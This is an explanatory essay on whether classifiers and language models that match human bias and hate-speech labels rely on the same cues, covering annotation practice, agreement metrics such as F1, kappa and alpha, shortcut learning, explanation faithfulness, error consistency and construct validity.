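# Does a model that matches human bias labels judge bias for the same reasons?

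## Bias labels and what "the same reasons" can mean

A bias label is a judgement that a piece of text is biased, hateful or toxic. People label news sentences and social media posts for research projects and moderation teams, and computer models label far more of them. Some of these models are classifiers, which learn from thousands of texts that people have already labelled. Others are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can label a text from written instructions alone. Researchers usually judge both kinds by label agreement, which is how often the model's labels match the human ones.

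A model can match human bias labels while responding to something in the text that the people ignored, so high agreement alone doesn't show that it judges bias for the same reasons. To tell whether it does, we need to know how people chose the labels, what the agreement scores measure, and what it would mean for a person and a model to share a reason.

### How people produce the labels

Researchers usually write guidelines on what counts as biased, then have several annotators label each text. The label that most annotators chose, called the majority label, becomes the reference answer. Many projects also collect rationales, the words or reasons an annotator gives in support of a label.

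*Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (Spinde, Plank and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of 3,700 sentences on 12 controversial topics from 14 US news outlets of the left, centre and right. The annotators were master's students with at least six months' experience working on media bias. For the first three weeks, the group met weekly to go over the labels. They kept a label only if the annotator could explain it, and they threw out one person's annotations for that reason. Each annotator first marked the words that induced bias and then labelled the whole sentence biased or non-biased. Five people labelled every sentence and the majority decided its label, while a word counted as biased if two of the five had marked it. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a balanced subset of this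 data. In that subset, a biased sentence has 1.7 marked words on average, and sentences are about 31 words long.

Bias labels depend on who assigns them. Crowdworkers on an earlier project had reviewed 1,700 of these sentences and called 60% of them biased. Eight trained annotators called 44% of the same sentences biased and marked fewer than half as many words.

In *HateXplain*, a study of hate speech, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) used lists of abusive terms to gather 20,148 posts from Twitter and from Gab, a network with little moderation. Three crowdworkers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal and named the group it targeted. The researchers set aside 919 posts on which all three chose different labels. If a majority labelled a post hateful or offensive, annotators then highlighted the parts that could justify the label, on average about five words in a post of 23.

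The order of these steps affects how strong a highlight is as evidence. In BABE, the same person marks the words and then labels the sentence. In HateXplain, the highlighting came after the majority label, and Mathew and colleagues note that they could not always get the original annotator to do it. Some of those rationales are one person's defence of a label that other people gave. Even a rationale from the original annotator records only what they pointed to, which may not be everything that influenced them. The definition behind the HateXplain labels is also hard to establish. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, had to borrow one from an older dataset whose three classes HateXplain had adopted. On both datasets the annotators agree only moderately, so the majority label often hides disagreement.

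### Scoring agreement

Suppose people call 20 of 100 sentences biased, and a model labels the same 100.

| | People: biased | People: unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Model: biased | 12 | 8 |
| Model: unbiased | 8 | 72 |

Accuracy is the share of matches, (12 + 72) / 100 = 0.84. This is only 0.04 above the 0.80 that a model would get by calling everything unbiased.

F1 scores one class at a time. For the biased class, precision is the share of the model's "biased" labels that people also gave (12 of 20), and recall is the share of people's "biased" labels that the model also gave (also 12 of 20). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.60. The same formula gives 0.90 for the unbiased class. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the class scores, here 0.75, and the model that calls everything unbiased drops to 0.44. Paschalides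 and colleagues chose macro F1 because the hateful share of their four test sets ranges from 24% to 69%, so accuracy would mostly reflect how much of each set is hateful.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Two judges who each called a random 20% of sentences biased would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 of them. Kappa divides the agreement above that level by the maximum possible agreement above it. With an observed agreement of 0.84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. Perfect agreement scores 1, and the model that calls everything unbiased scores 0.

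Spinde and colleagues' best model reached a macro F1 of 0.804 on BABE, and Chen and colleagues later got 0.863 with a larger model on their balanced subset. These are good scores, but accuracy, macro F1 and kappa are all calculated from the same four counts (true and false positives and negatives), which don't record the wording of the sentences. Two models with identical counts could be responding to quite different things.

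### Cues

Cues are features of a text that can affect a judge's judgement. This invented news sentence contains examples: "The mayor finally admitted that migrants had jumped the queue for public housing, the Harbour Ledger reports."

"Finally admitted" implies guilt and delay where "said" would not, and "jumped the queue" expresses disapproval. This is loaded wording, the kind of bias that BABE covers. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) calls it lexical bias and offers a test for it, which is whether an editor can replace the words and keep the content.

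"Migrants" is an identity term, a word for a group of people. Such terms are relevant to hate speech because most definitions describe it as abuse aimed at a group, but mentioning a group is not itself abuse. Mathew and colleagues cite earlier findings that classifiers flag harmless comments because they contain words such as "gay" or "muslim".

The closing clause names the outlet, and readers have views about outlets. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites a 2018 survey in which half of right-wing respondents thought the BBC leaned left and 41% of left-wing respondents thought it leaned right. Models can also pick up the outlet, and not only from a name in the text. The experiments in *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) treat name, logo and web domain as separate cues to credibility. The training method in *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020) was already meant to stop a classifier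 from learning to recognise the source instead of the bias.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the data but isn't what the label should record. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits an extreme case, a fake-news collection whose real and fake articles come from entirely separate publishers. A model can label these articles correctly by telling the publishers apart, without assessing whether the articles are true.

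People and models also don't always give signs of the source the same weight. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people and three language models the same news comments under different author labels. People rated comments with logical fallacies at 3.35 out of 5 for logical accuracy when the label named a human author, compared with 2.40 when there was no label. The models' ratings hardly changed. Spotting fallacies is a different task from spotting bias, but the author label is also a sign of the source.

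Framing is harder to locate because it lies in what a writer includes and where, and it can span a sentence or a whole article. Fan and colleagues compared how Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post reported the same 100 events. Of the 1,727 biased passages their annotators found, 72% were what they call informational bias, meaning tangential, speculative or background content that sways the reader. In one of their examples, Fox reported that candidates demanding the release of the Mueller report were also collecting supporters' email addresses, a detail that would be harmless in an article about campaigning.

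Nearly half of the informational bias was inside quotation marks, where the outlet chose to print a politician's slanted words. A model will misjudge these passages if it ignores the quotation marks or if it discounts everything inside them.

Bias can also come from missing context. If the mayor went on to explain that the families had emergency priority, leaving that out is itself the bias. The label rules in *You Are What You Read* (2026), a dataset of Hindi political news, cover this under "selection bias", as when one party's scandal gets no coverage while a similar story about its rival gets plenty. Fan and colleagues' annotators settled disagreements over a detail's relevance by checking whether the other outlets had printed it. A classifier given one sentence at a time, as on BABE, cannot make that check.

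### Three things "the same reasons" can mean

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that much research on explaining models assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This is a strict version of the inference from shared labels to shared reasons. Even if the assumption is true, it does little to support that inference here, because it concerns all the predictions a model could make, and a test set samples only a few hundred or a few thousand.

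Suppose annotators label the Ledger sentence biased and mark "finally admitted" and "jumped the queue", and a model also labels it biased. What could it mean to say that the model and the annotators chose that label for the same reasons?

"The same reasons" might mean that the model states the reasons an annotator would give. Asked to explain its label, the model answers that "finally admitted" implies wrongdoing, and an annotator would agree. But suppose the sentence instead reads "The mayor said that migrants had received public housing ahead of others on the list, the Harbour Ledger reports." If the model still answers "biased", and changes its answer only when the last clause is removed, then the label depended on the newspaper's name and not on the phrase the model cited.

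A stronger claim is that the model's output depends on the same cues as people's judgments do. Reasoning alignment is the degree to which people and the model give each cue similar weight across many texts. It can be high even when the model explains its output badly or, like most classifiers, cannot explain it at all.

The third claim is that the model and people apply the same construct, the concept that the label should measure. A model could change its answer to "unbiased" when the verbs are made neutral and still apply a different construct. Replacing "migrants" with "landlords" in the original sentence can test for this. Annotators who are looking for slanted word choice, whoever its target, should still call the sentence biased. If the model now calls it unbiased, it was measuring something else, perhaps hostility towards vulnerable groups, which its answer to the original sentence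 would not have shown. The swap also reveals a cue that the earlier edits missed, so the second and third claims overlap, but the third is about the rule that connects the cues across texts.

People who use the same word may not share a construct, so sharing one is a demanding standard for a model. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, had 354 people rate news articles for "linguistic bias" under one of three definitions from the literature. On a six-point scale, the mean rating was 3.77 for the definition about word choice, 3.40 for the one about grammar that shifts who seems responsible, and 2.97 for the one about demeaning labels. Four language models' ratings differed by 1.1 to 1.5 points between the highest-rated and lowest-rated definitions, more than people's did.

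A written definition also doesn't guarantee that a model trained on the resulting labels will follow it. *DefVerify* (2024) checked models trained on six hate speech datasets against each dataset's own definition. For most of the datasets, the models failed on aspects of hate speech that the definition explicitly mentions.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should distinguish between the plausibility and the faithfulness of an explanation. Plausibility is how well the explanation matches the reason people would give, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what produced the model's output. The model that cited "finally admitted" when it was responding to the newspaper's name gave a plausible but unfaithful explanation. A faithful explanation would have cited the newspaper, though the annotators might have found that implausible.

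Both terms also apply to attributions, the scores for how much each word contributed to a model's output. Attributions can be unfaithful even though researchers compute them from the model, which can make them seem more trustworthy than the model's own account. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a made-up system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better with this system because they would learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how it decides. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all. By the same logic, the overlap between a model's attributions and the words people highlighted measures plausibility.

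Researchers can test faithfulness in other ways, but the methods are unsettled. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, whose results can differ between tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still lists faithfulness as an open validation problem. Explanations support the claim about shared cues only if the model's explanation is faithful and also matches people's explanations, since a match alone supports only the claim about stated reasons.

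### Why it matters in practice

A model that agrees with people by using a shortcut will keep agreeing only where the shortcut works. Paschalides and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. It scored a macro F1 of at least 0.80 on held-out comments from the same collection, but only 0.273 on HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 purpose-written test cases. Answering "not hateful" every time would score about 0.24. Shortcuts are not the only possible explanation for the drop, because the two datasets also differ in their definitions and sources, but the score on the held-out comments did not indicate that the model would do so poorly on HateCheck.

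Fairness between groups is a second reason to care. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models on HateCheck, and each scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, the average of recall on the two classes. They then compared versions of 421 sentence templates that differ only in the group named. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the six other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. A high overall score can hide this gap because the extra misses are few and fall on one group.

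Reasons also matter to the people a label affects. A journalist whose article gets flagged can reasonably ask what was wrong with it, and Chen and colleagues expect journalists to dismiss a system that can't answer. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which highlighting biased words raised how much bias readers perceived, while a summary bar lowered it. Unfaithful highlights direct readers to words that played no part in the model's decision. The stakes are higher when a label leads to the removal of someone's post or account. Paschalides and colleagues tried splitting the hate speech decision into separate questions, such as whether a text targets a group and whether it is abusive. They warn against using the models' answers as verified reasons for sanctions, because without human labels for each question nobody can tell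 which answers are wrong.

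## What label agreement can establish by itself

### Two models with the same score

In a simplified example, people label 1,000 news sentences for bias, judging only by loaded wording, and label half of them biased. Some of the sentences name the Harbour Ledger, a fictional newspaper that often uses loaded wording. The two cues coincide in 900 sentences, of which 450 have loaded wording and name the Ledger, and 450 have neither cue. The other 100 are conflict items, which are texts where two cues that usually go together point to different labels. Fifty of them have loaded wording but don't name the Ledger, and fifty name the Ledger in neutral wording.

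Model S has learned only the shortcut of answering "biased" whenever the Ledger appears. Real classifiers sometimes recognise outlets in this way. Model H judges by the wording, as people do, but gets a random 10% of sentences wrong.

| | Model S | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where the cues coincide (900) | 900 | 810 |
| Correct on conflict items (100) | 0 | 90 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
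| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy if the cues coincide in only 60% of new data | 60% | 90% |

Both models have 450 true positives, 450 true negatives and 50 errors of each type, so they have the same F1 score and the same kappa, (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. But S gets every conflict item wrong, while H gets 90% of them right. Their overall scores would differ only on a set of sentences in which the Ledger and loaded wording were less closely linked.

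If a model's overall accuracy is A and the cues coincide on a share c of the items, its accuracy on the conflict items must be at least (A − c) / (1 − c), even if it gets all the other items right. When A and c are both 0.90, this minimum is zero, so an overall score of 90% is compatible with any conflict score from 0% to 100%. A model that scored 95% on the same sentences would have to get at least half the conflict items right. If the cues coincided in only 60% of sentences, an overall score of 90% would guarantee at least 75% on the conflict items.

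The expression is kappa with the shortcut's accuracy in place of chance agreement. That seems the right comparison here, because a model that has found a good shortcut can easily beat chance. Agreement shows which cues a model uses only to the extent that the test set includes examples where those cues predict different labels.

A researcher can calculate c only for a shortcut they have already thought of, such as outlet names. H's score on the conflict items rules out the Ledger rule, but it doesn't rule out a third cue that occurs with loaded wording even in those items, such as the topic of the sentence.

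### Why held-out data doesn't settle it

Researchers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so any coincidence in the training part is likely to appear in the test part too. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrated this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules would have worked: sorting by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by location. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the locations changed. It had learned the location rule, and testing it on more pictures with the old layout would not have revealed this.

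Language models can also score almost the same on a standard test and differ widely on conflict items. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. On pairs in which the subject and object had swapped places, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. These pairs are conflict items because the two sentences share all their words, which in the training data usually meant that one followed from the other, but here neither does.

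The copies had the same architecture and training data, so the shortcut in the data can't explain why some relied on it so much more than others. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They called it underspecification, in which a training procedure can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They distinguish it from the case where a model must use the shortcut to get the best possible score. Identically trained models should then share the defect, whereas under underspecification the defect depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed.

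In one of their experiments, 100 BERT models had to identify whom a pronoun referred to. Accuracy varied only from 96.0% to 96.5%. Using sentences where gender was irrelevant to the answer, the researchers also measured the correlation between each model's handling of "he" and "she" and the actual share of women in each profession. That correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relationship to accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.08), so choosing the most accurate model would not have been a way to avoid the stereotype. Because models trained the same way can differ this much, a good result on conflict items applies only to the trained model that was tested, and anyone who retrains it with a new seed should run the test again.

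*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) concluded that, without further assumptions, scores on familiar data can't identify which model will do well on different data. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for cases where comparably accurate models assign the same label to the same input based on different evidence. S and H do this on 810 of the 1,000 sentences, so even agreement on individual sentences doesn't show that two models use the same cues.

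One remedy is to control how often the shortcut and the correct label coincide. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes an image test in which the experimenters set how often an object's texture matches its category, then report accuracy separately for matching and conflicting images. They also count how often a model gives the answer that the texture suggests. This count is useful with three labels, such as HateXplain's hateful, offensive and normal, because a model can be wrong without having followed the shortcut. With two labels it would be redundant, since every wrong answer on a conflicting item is the one the shortcut suggests.

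### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

When a model agrees with people on most items, a natural next step is to look at the ones it gets wrong. If people fail on the same items, the model may work the way they do.

Accurate judges overlap a great deal by chance, though. Two independent judges who are each right 95% of the time will both be right on 0.95 × 0.95 of the items and both wrong on 0.05 × 0.05, which adds up to 90.5%. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency that removes this chance level. It is Cohen's kappa again, applied to whether each judge was right instead of to the labels:

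error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

Here overlap is the share of items on which the judges are both right or both wrong. For accuracies p and q, the overlap expected by chance is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Suppose our two judges each make 50 errors on 1,000 items. The expected overlap is then 0.905, and by chance they would share two or three errors. If they share 25, the observed overlap is 0.95 and error consistency is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47.

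Error consistency needs a correct answer that doesn't come from either judge. That is easy with photographs, since a picture of a dog shows a dog whatever anyone answers. With bias labels, the reference answer is usually the human majority label, which makes the majority 100% accurate by definition. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that the measure is then zero for any model that makes errors. A workable version for bias would compare the model with individual annotators and score each annotator against the majority of the others. The best-known results come from vision and apply to bias labels only by analogy.

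The most relevant images in *Beyond accuracy* were conflict items, with the shape of one object and the texture of another. On these images, error consistency averaged 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 sets of altered images. On 12 of the sets, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors, but on the other five, accuracy predicted human-like errors almost perfectly.

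Results for current models are also mixed. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes of objects that ten people had also tried to identify. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the error consistency that people had with one another (0.489). The median for the other 30 was 78% of that level. Across all the models, the rank correlation between accuracy and error consistency was 0.38. The four exceptions were all commercial models, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so high accuracy and human-like errors can go together. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) found no model close to the human level on distorted photographs, but they did not test commercial models of this kind. The vision transformers they tested were often the most accurate on clear images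 and had the least human-like errors on mildly distorted ones.

Some of this gap may be an artefact of the measure. Klein and colleagues show that a difference in accuracy limits how high error consistency can be. The people in the silhouette experiment were right about 72% of the time. A model that was right 95% of the time could score no more than about 0.24 against such a person, even if it failed only where that person failed. Athreya and Malladi maintain that accuracy does not constrain their measure, which seems too strong given this limit. But they also report that several models match the leaders' accuracy and still fall short of the human level, which the limit can't explain. The sample of 80 images is also small, since Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials at an accuracy of around 75%. When they reanalysed the 2021 data, many of the differences between models were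 not statistically significant, but people still erred more like one another than like models.

Making the same errors as people doesn't prove that a model uses the same cues. *Beyond accuracy* compares this to Quicksort and Mergesort, two procedures that sort a list by different steps and always produce the same output. Xu and colleagues found that convolutional networks, a type of image classifier known to rely on texture, made fairly human-like errors on mildly distorted photographs. One explanation they offer is that shape and texture usually occur together, so different strategies lead to the same answers. Under some of the heavier distortions, the networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Errors can also match because an item is hard. A sarcastic headline might mislead both an annotator who missed the joke and a model that never used tone as a cue.

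Geirhos and colleagues also claim the converse in *Beyond accuracy*, that zero error consistency means two judges are not using the same strategy. But low error consistency is evidence against shared cues only when people's errors are systematic. Suppose an annotator labels by loaded wording, as H does, but also slips at random on 10% of sentences. The annotator and H will be both right or both wrong on 82% of sentences, which is the chance level, so their error consistency is zero although they use the same cue. Comparing the annotator with S also gives zero. It therefore matters that error consistency between people was 0.331, because this shows that their errors had a pattern ResNet-50 could have matched. ResNet-50 mostly did not match it.

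### When agreement is good evidence

Low agreement can count against shared reasons if noise in the labels can't explain it. If individual annotators match the majority label 85% of the time, there is reason to suspect that a model that matches it 60% of the time judges for different reasons, but no reason to suspect this of a model at 83%. The model at 60% might still be using the same cues as people but applying them inconsistently. Psychologists separate these possibilities with the lens model equation, which splits agreement into how well two judges' cue weights match and how consistently each judge applies them.

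High agreement is informative when measured on conflict items, and more so when those items are diverse. H gets 90 of the 100 right, which a model following the Ledger rule could not do. Researchers could add a set of sentences in which loaded wording and identity terms point to different labels, and another in which loaded wording and topic do. A model that matched the human labels on every set would have to be using the wording or something that tracks it across all the sets. Each new set makes the second possibility less plausible but never fully rules it out.

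Agreement on ordinary texts can also be informative if we look at which texts produce disagreement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one concept from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 random texts for each concept. The three, all doctoral students, labelled the texts without discussing them, and 13 language models worked from the same written instructions. All but one of the models, an older and weaker one, agreed with the human coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another. When the coders were divided on a text, the models tended to be divided on it too. Clarifying a vague set of instructions raised agreement both among the coders and between coders and models.

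The authors call this kind of pattern "validity-relevant evidence", and that seems fair. S would not produce it, because S would disagree with people only on the 100 conflict items, where the wording leaves people in no doubt, and never on the sentences that people find difficult. The result is therefore evidence against a crude shortcut that often gives the wrong label, but much weaker evidence against one that rarely does. If 1% of the texts in a collection are conflict items, a random sample of 100 texts has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none.

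We can't assume that people and models find the same items hard in every task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that they did on 160 problems about inferring the most likely explanation. People got 84.6% right on the problems that at least three quarters of the models solved, and 48.7% on those that at least three quarters failed. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found the reverse, a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 types of task. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models struggled to count objects. The researchers had written the prompts to make models fail, which probably exaggerates the contrast. Still, the overlap in difficult items that Nakamura and colleagues found in political texts should be tested on bias labels before anyone relies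 on it.

### Agreement as one part of validity

Social scientists developed measurement theory to assess whether a score captures the concept it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges, using an existing list of seven components of construct validity. Agreement with human labels falls under only one of these, convergent validity, which is the extent to which a measure correlates with other measures of the same concept.

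Several of the other kinds of validity bear directly on a bias classifier. Content validity requires the classifier to cover everything in the definition of bias, so a model that responds only to loaded words would fall short if the definition also mentions omission. Discriminant validity concerns whether the scores are measuring some other construct, and S fails this test. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the scores. In practice, most researchers stop at convergent validity. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review, found that comparison with reference labels was the most common check on measurements made with language models.

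The consequences can be serious even when agreement looks tolerable. Suppose a researcher uses S to compare the Ledger with other newspapers in the new data where the cues coincide 60% of the time. People would label 60% of the Ledger sentences and 40% of the others as biased. S would label 100% and 0% as biased, making a modest difference absolute. H would label 58% and 42% as biased.

*Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which four language models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the 19 codes, the models' errors varied with who was being interviewed. On the code for low educational ambition, the errors were large enough to reverse the direction of a finding. A classifier trained on the human codes had this problem with only one code. The language models' agreement with the human codes was low (the best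 had a mean F1 of 0.41), but a higher average score would not by itself have shown that the remaining errors were spread evenly across interviewees.

Pita argues that agreement makes a model a reliable coder but is not evidence of validity. This is close to right for a random sample of ordinary texts but too strong as a general claim, because agreement on well-chosen conflict items does help to establish what a model is measuring.

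Pita also discusses an experiment in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and scored how attracted the daters were to each other. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.21 to 0.35, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters had exchanged contact details. On Pita's reading, both had taken negative phrasing as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. If so, the model and the people shared a reason that made their judgments less valid.

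Convergent validity depends on the human labels being valid. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) warns that coders can agree consistently on the wrong thing, and Chehbouni and colleagues point to vague instructions that annotators interpret differently. A majority label may then combine judgements that people made for different reasons, in which case there is no single set of human cues for the model to match.

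## How far people agree with one another on labels and on reasons

We need to know how much people agree with one another about bias before we ask whether a model judges it the way they do. If two annotators often choose different labels, or the same label for different reasons, a model can't match both.

### Agreement on labels

With more than two annotators, researchers usually report Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of Cohen's kappa that can handle any number of annotators and missing labels. It compares two rates of disagreement:

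alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is how often two people's labels for the same text differ. Expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset differ. Alpha is 1 if nobody disagrees and 0 if observed disagreement equals expected disagreement.

Spinde's *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (2021) reports an alpha of 0.40 for the sentence labels in BABE, a news dataset by Spinde and colleagues, which is high for media bias. *A Domain-adaptive Pre-training Approach for Language Bias Detection in News* (2022) gives the figure as 0.39 and uses only BABE because no other bias dataset has labels of similar quality. An alpha of 0.40 means that annotators disagree 60% as often as they would by chance. If about half of all labels are "biased", two random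 labels differ about half the time, so two annotators disagree on about 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of sentences.

Alpha doesn't show how that disagreement is spread across the sentences. Five annotators form ten pairs, and the number of pairs that disagree depends on how the vote splits.

| Vote | Pairs that disagree | Annotators who match the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| 4–1 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
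| 3–2 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 5 |

Suppose one dataset has 5–0 votes on half its sentences and 3–2 votes on the rest, while another has 5–0 votes on a quarter and 4–1 votes on the rest. Pairs of annotators disagree 30% of the time in both, so both have an alpha of 0.40. But one annotator changing their vote could reverse the majority label on half the sentences in the first dataset and on none in the second. Anyone who sees only the majority labels can't tell the two datasets apart.

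The average annotator would match the majority on 80% of sentences in the 3–2 dataset and 85% in the 4–1 dataset. Chen and colleagues' classifier, with a macro F1 of 0.863 on a balanced part of BABE, therefore agrees with the majority about as well as the annotators did, and perhaps slightly better. Voting cancels out individual annotators' mistakes, and a model trained on majority labels benefits from this, so higher agreement wouldn't necessarily make the classifier a better judge of bias.

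Agreement on hate speech varies with the material and the annotators. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.42 for the labels in HateXplain, where three crowdworkers chose among three labels. Alpha is 0.75 for HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, but those labels came from two experts who only had to decide whether each comment was offensive.

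### Same label, different reasons

People can also agree on a label and disagree about why it fits. The most detailed evidence comes from natural language inference, in which annotators read a short context and decide whether a statement is true, is false or could be either. Researchers have collected labels, highlights and written explanations from the same people for this task, though it is not bias labelling.

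In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), 48 crowdworkers judged 122 pairs of texts, with at least ten people per pair. Each person chose a label, explained it and highlighted the words that mattered most to the explanation. Agreement on the highlighted words (alpha) was 0.22. It was only slightly higher among people who had chosen the same label, between 0.25 and 0.31.

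Annotators can also highlight the same words but choose different labels. In one example, the context mentioned a "metaphor" devised by a master manipulator, while in the statement the manipulator had created a "simile". Three annotators highlighted exactly those two words but gave three different labels, because they had different ideas of how metaphors relate to similes. Highlights show which words mattered to an annotator, but not how the annotator got from those words to the label.

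The written explanations show some of what is missing. In another pair, the speaker was sick of winter because everything looked dead, and the statement was "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators called the statement false, one because the context was about winter and the other because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. Jiang and colleagues found different reasons for the same label in 16 of the 122 pairs. Some of the disagreement over highlights was probably noise, since the interface let people drag across whole clauses.

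Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted the explanations from Jiang and colleagues' dataset and another into eight types of reasoning, such as drawing on world knowledge or noting that the context doesn't mention something. They compared four annotators in each dataset. When all four chose the same label, two annotators gave the same type of reason 62% of the time in Jiang and colleagues' data and 76% in the other. When the four split across three labels, the rates fell to 54% and 50%.

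Annotators who gave the same type of reason were more likely to agree on the label than annotators who chose the same label were to agree on the type of reason. This may be partly due to the categories, since explanations of the "not mentioned" type mostly go with the answer "could be either", and two people who both give one will usually have chosen the same label. Differences between individuals are harder to explain this way. On the same set of more than 100 pairs, one annotator drew inferences from world knowledge in 54% of explanations and another did so in 16%.

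*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, November 2026) reports a study in which the same five people judged each of 225 statements against a written caption and later against the photograph the caption described. The researchers then compared each person's two explanations for the 170 statements on which the pattern of disagreement had changed, making 850 comparisons. In 234 of these, the person kept both the label and the reason. In another 157, they kept the label but changed the reason. Changed reasons are unsurprising when the evidence changes, but a dataset that stored only labels would not record them.

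People in this study were also fairly confident when they disagreed. When they split three to two on a caption, their average confidence was 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous, so many of these disagreements don't seem to come from guessing.

We don't know how much of this carries over to bias. Whether a statement follows from a context depends on how two texts relate, whereas a single slur can be most of the reason for calling a post hateful. We might therefore expect people to agree more about which words matter when they judge hateful posts. Alpha for the highlighted words is higher in HateXplain, at 0.49 compared with 0.22 in the inference data, but annotators still disagree a lot. For pairs of annotators, Muscato and colleagues divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had, and got an average of 0.35. At that rate, two people who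 each highlight five words have two or three in common.

### Whose reasons a model matches

In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) tested whether models' reasons match those of some groups of annotators better than others. If annotators' reasons differed only at random, a model would match everyone's about equally well.

The 744 crowdworkers who remained after exclusions came from six groups, combining three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White) with two age bands (under 36 and over 37). Each worked on one of three datasets. Two were sentiment datasets, in which people judged whether a sentence from a product or film review was positive or negative. The third contained multiple-choice common-sense questions, such as where you would find people standing in a line outside. Each person labeled about ten items and marked the words that supported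 each label. Every item went to one person from each group.

People who choose different labels will naturally mark different words, so Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues compared reasons only on the 522 items where all six people had chosen the same label. Even on these items, white annotators' highlights were the most similar to other people's on average, and young Black annotators' were the least similar, especially on the sentiment tasks.

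The researchers then trained 16 BERT-generation language models on each task and used two attribution methods to score the words in each sentence. To compare a model with a group of people, they kept the highest-scoring words, about as many as that group usually marked, and measured their overlap with the group's highlights using F1. With one of the methods, F1 averaged 0.29, and the gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054.

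On the sentiment tasks, the models matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except that on film reviews they matched young White annotators better than older White ones. On the common-sense questions, the groups hardly differed. How well a model predicted a group's labels did not correlate with how well it matched the group's highlights. Larger models were generally better at predicting labels, but in most comparisons they matched the highlights less well. Their gaps between groups were no smaller.

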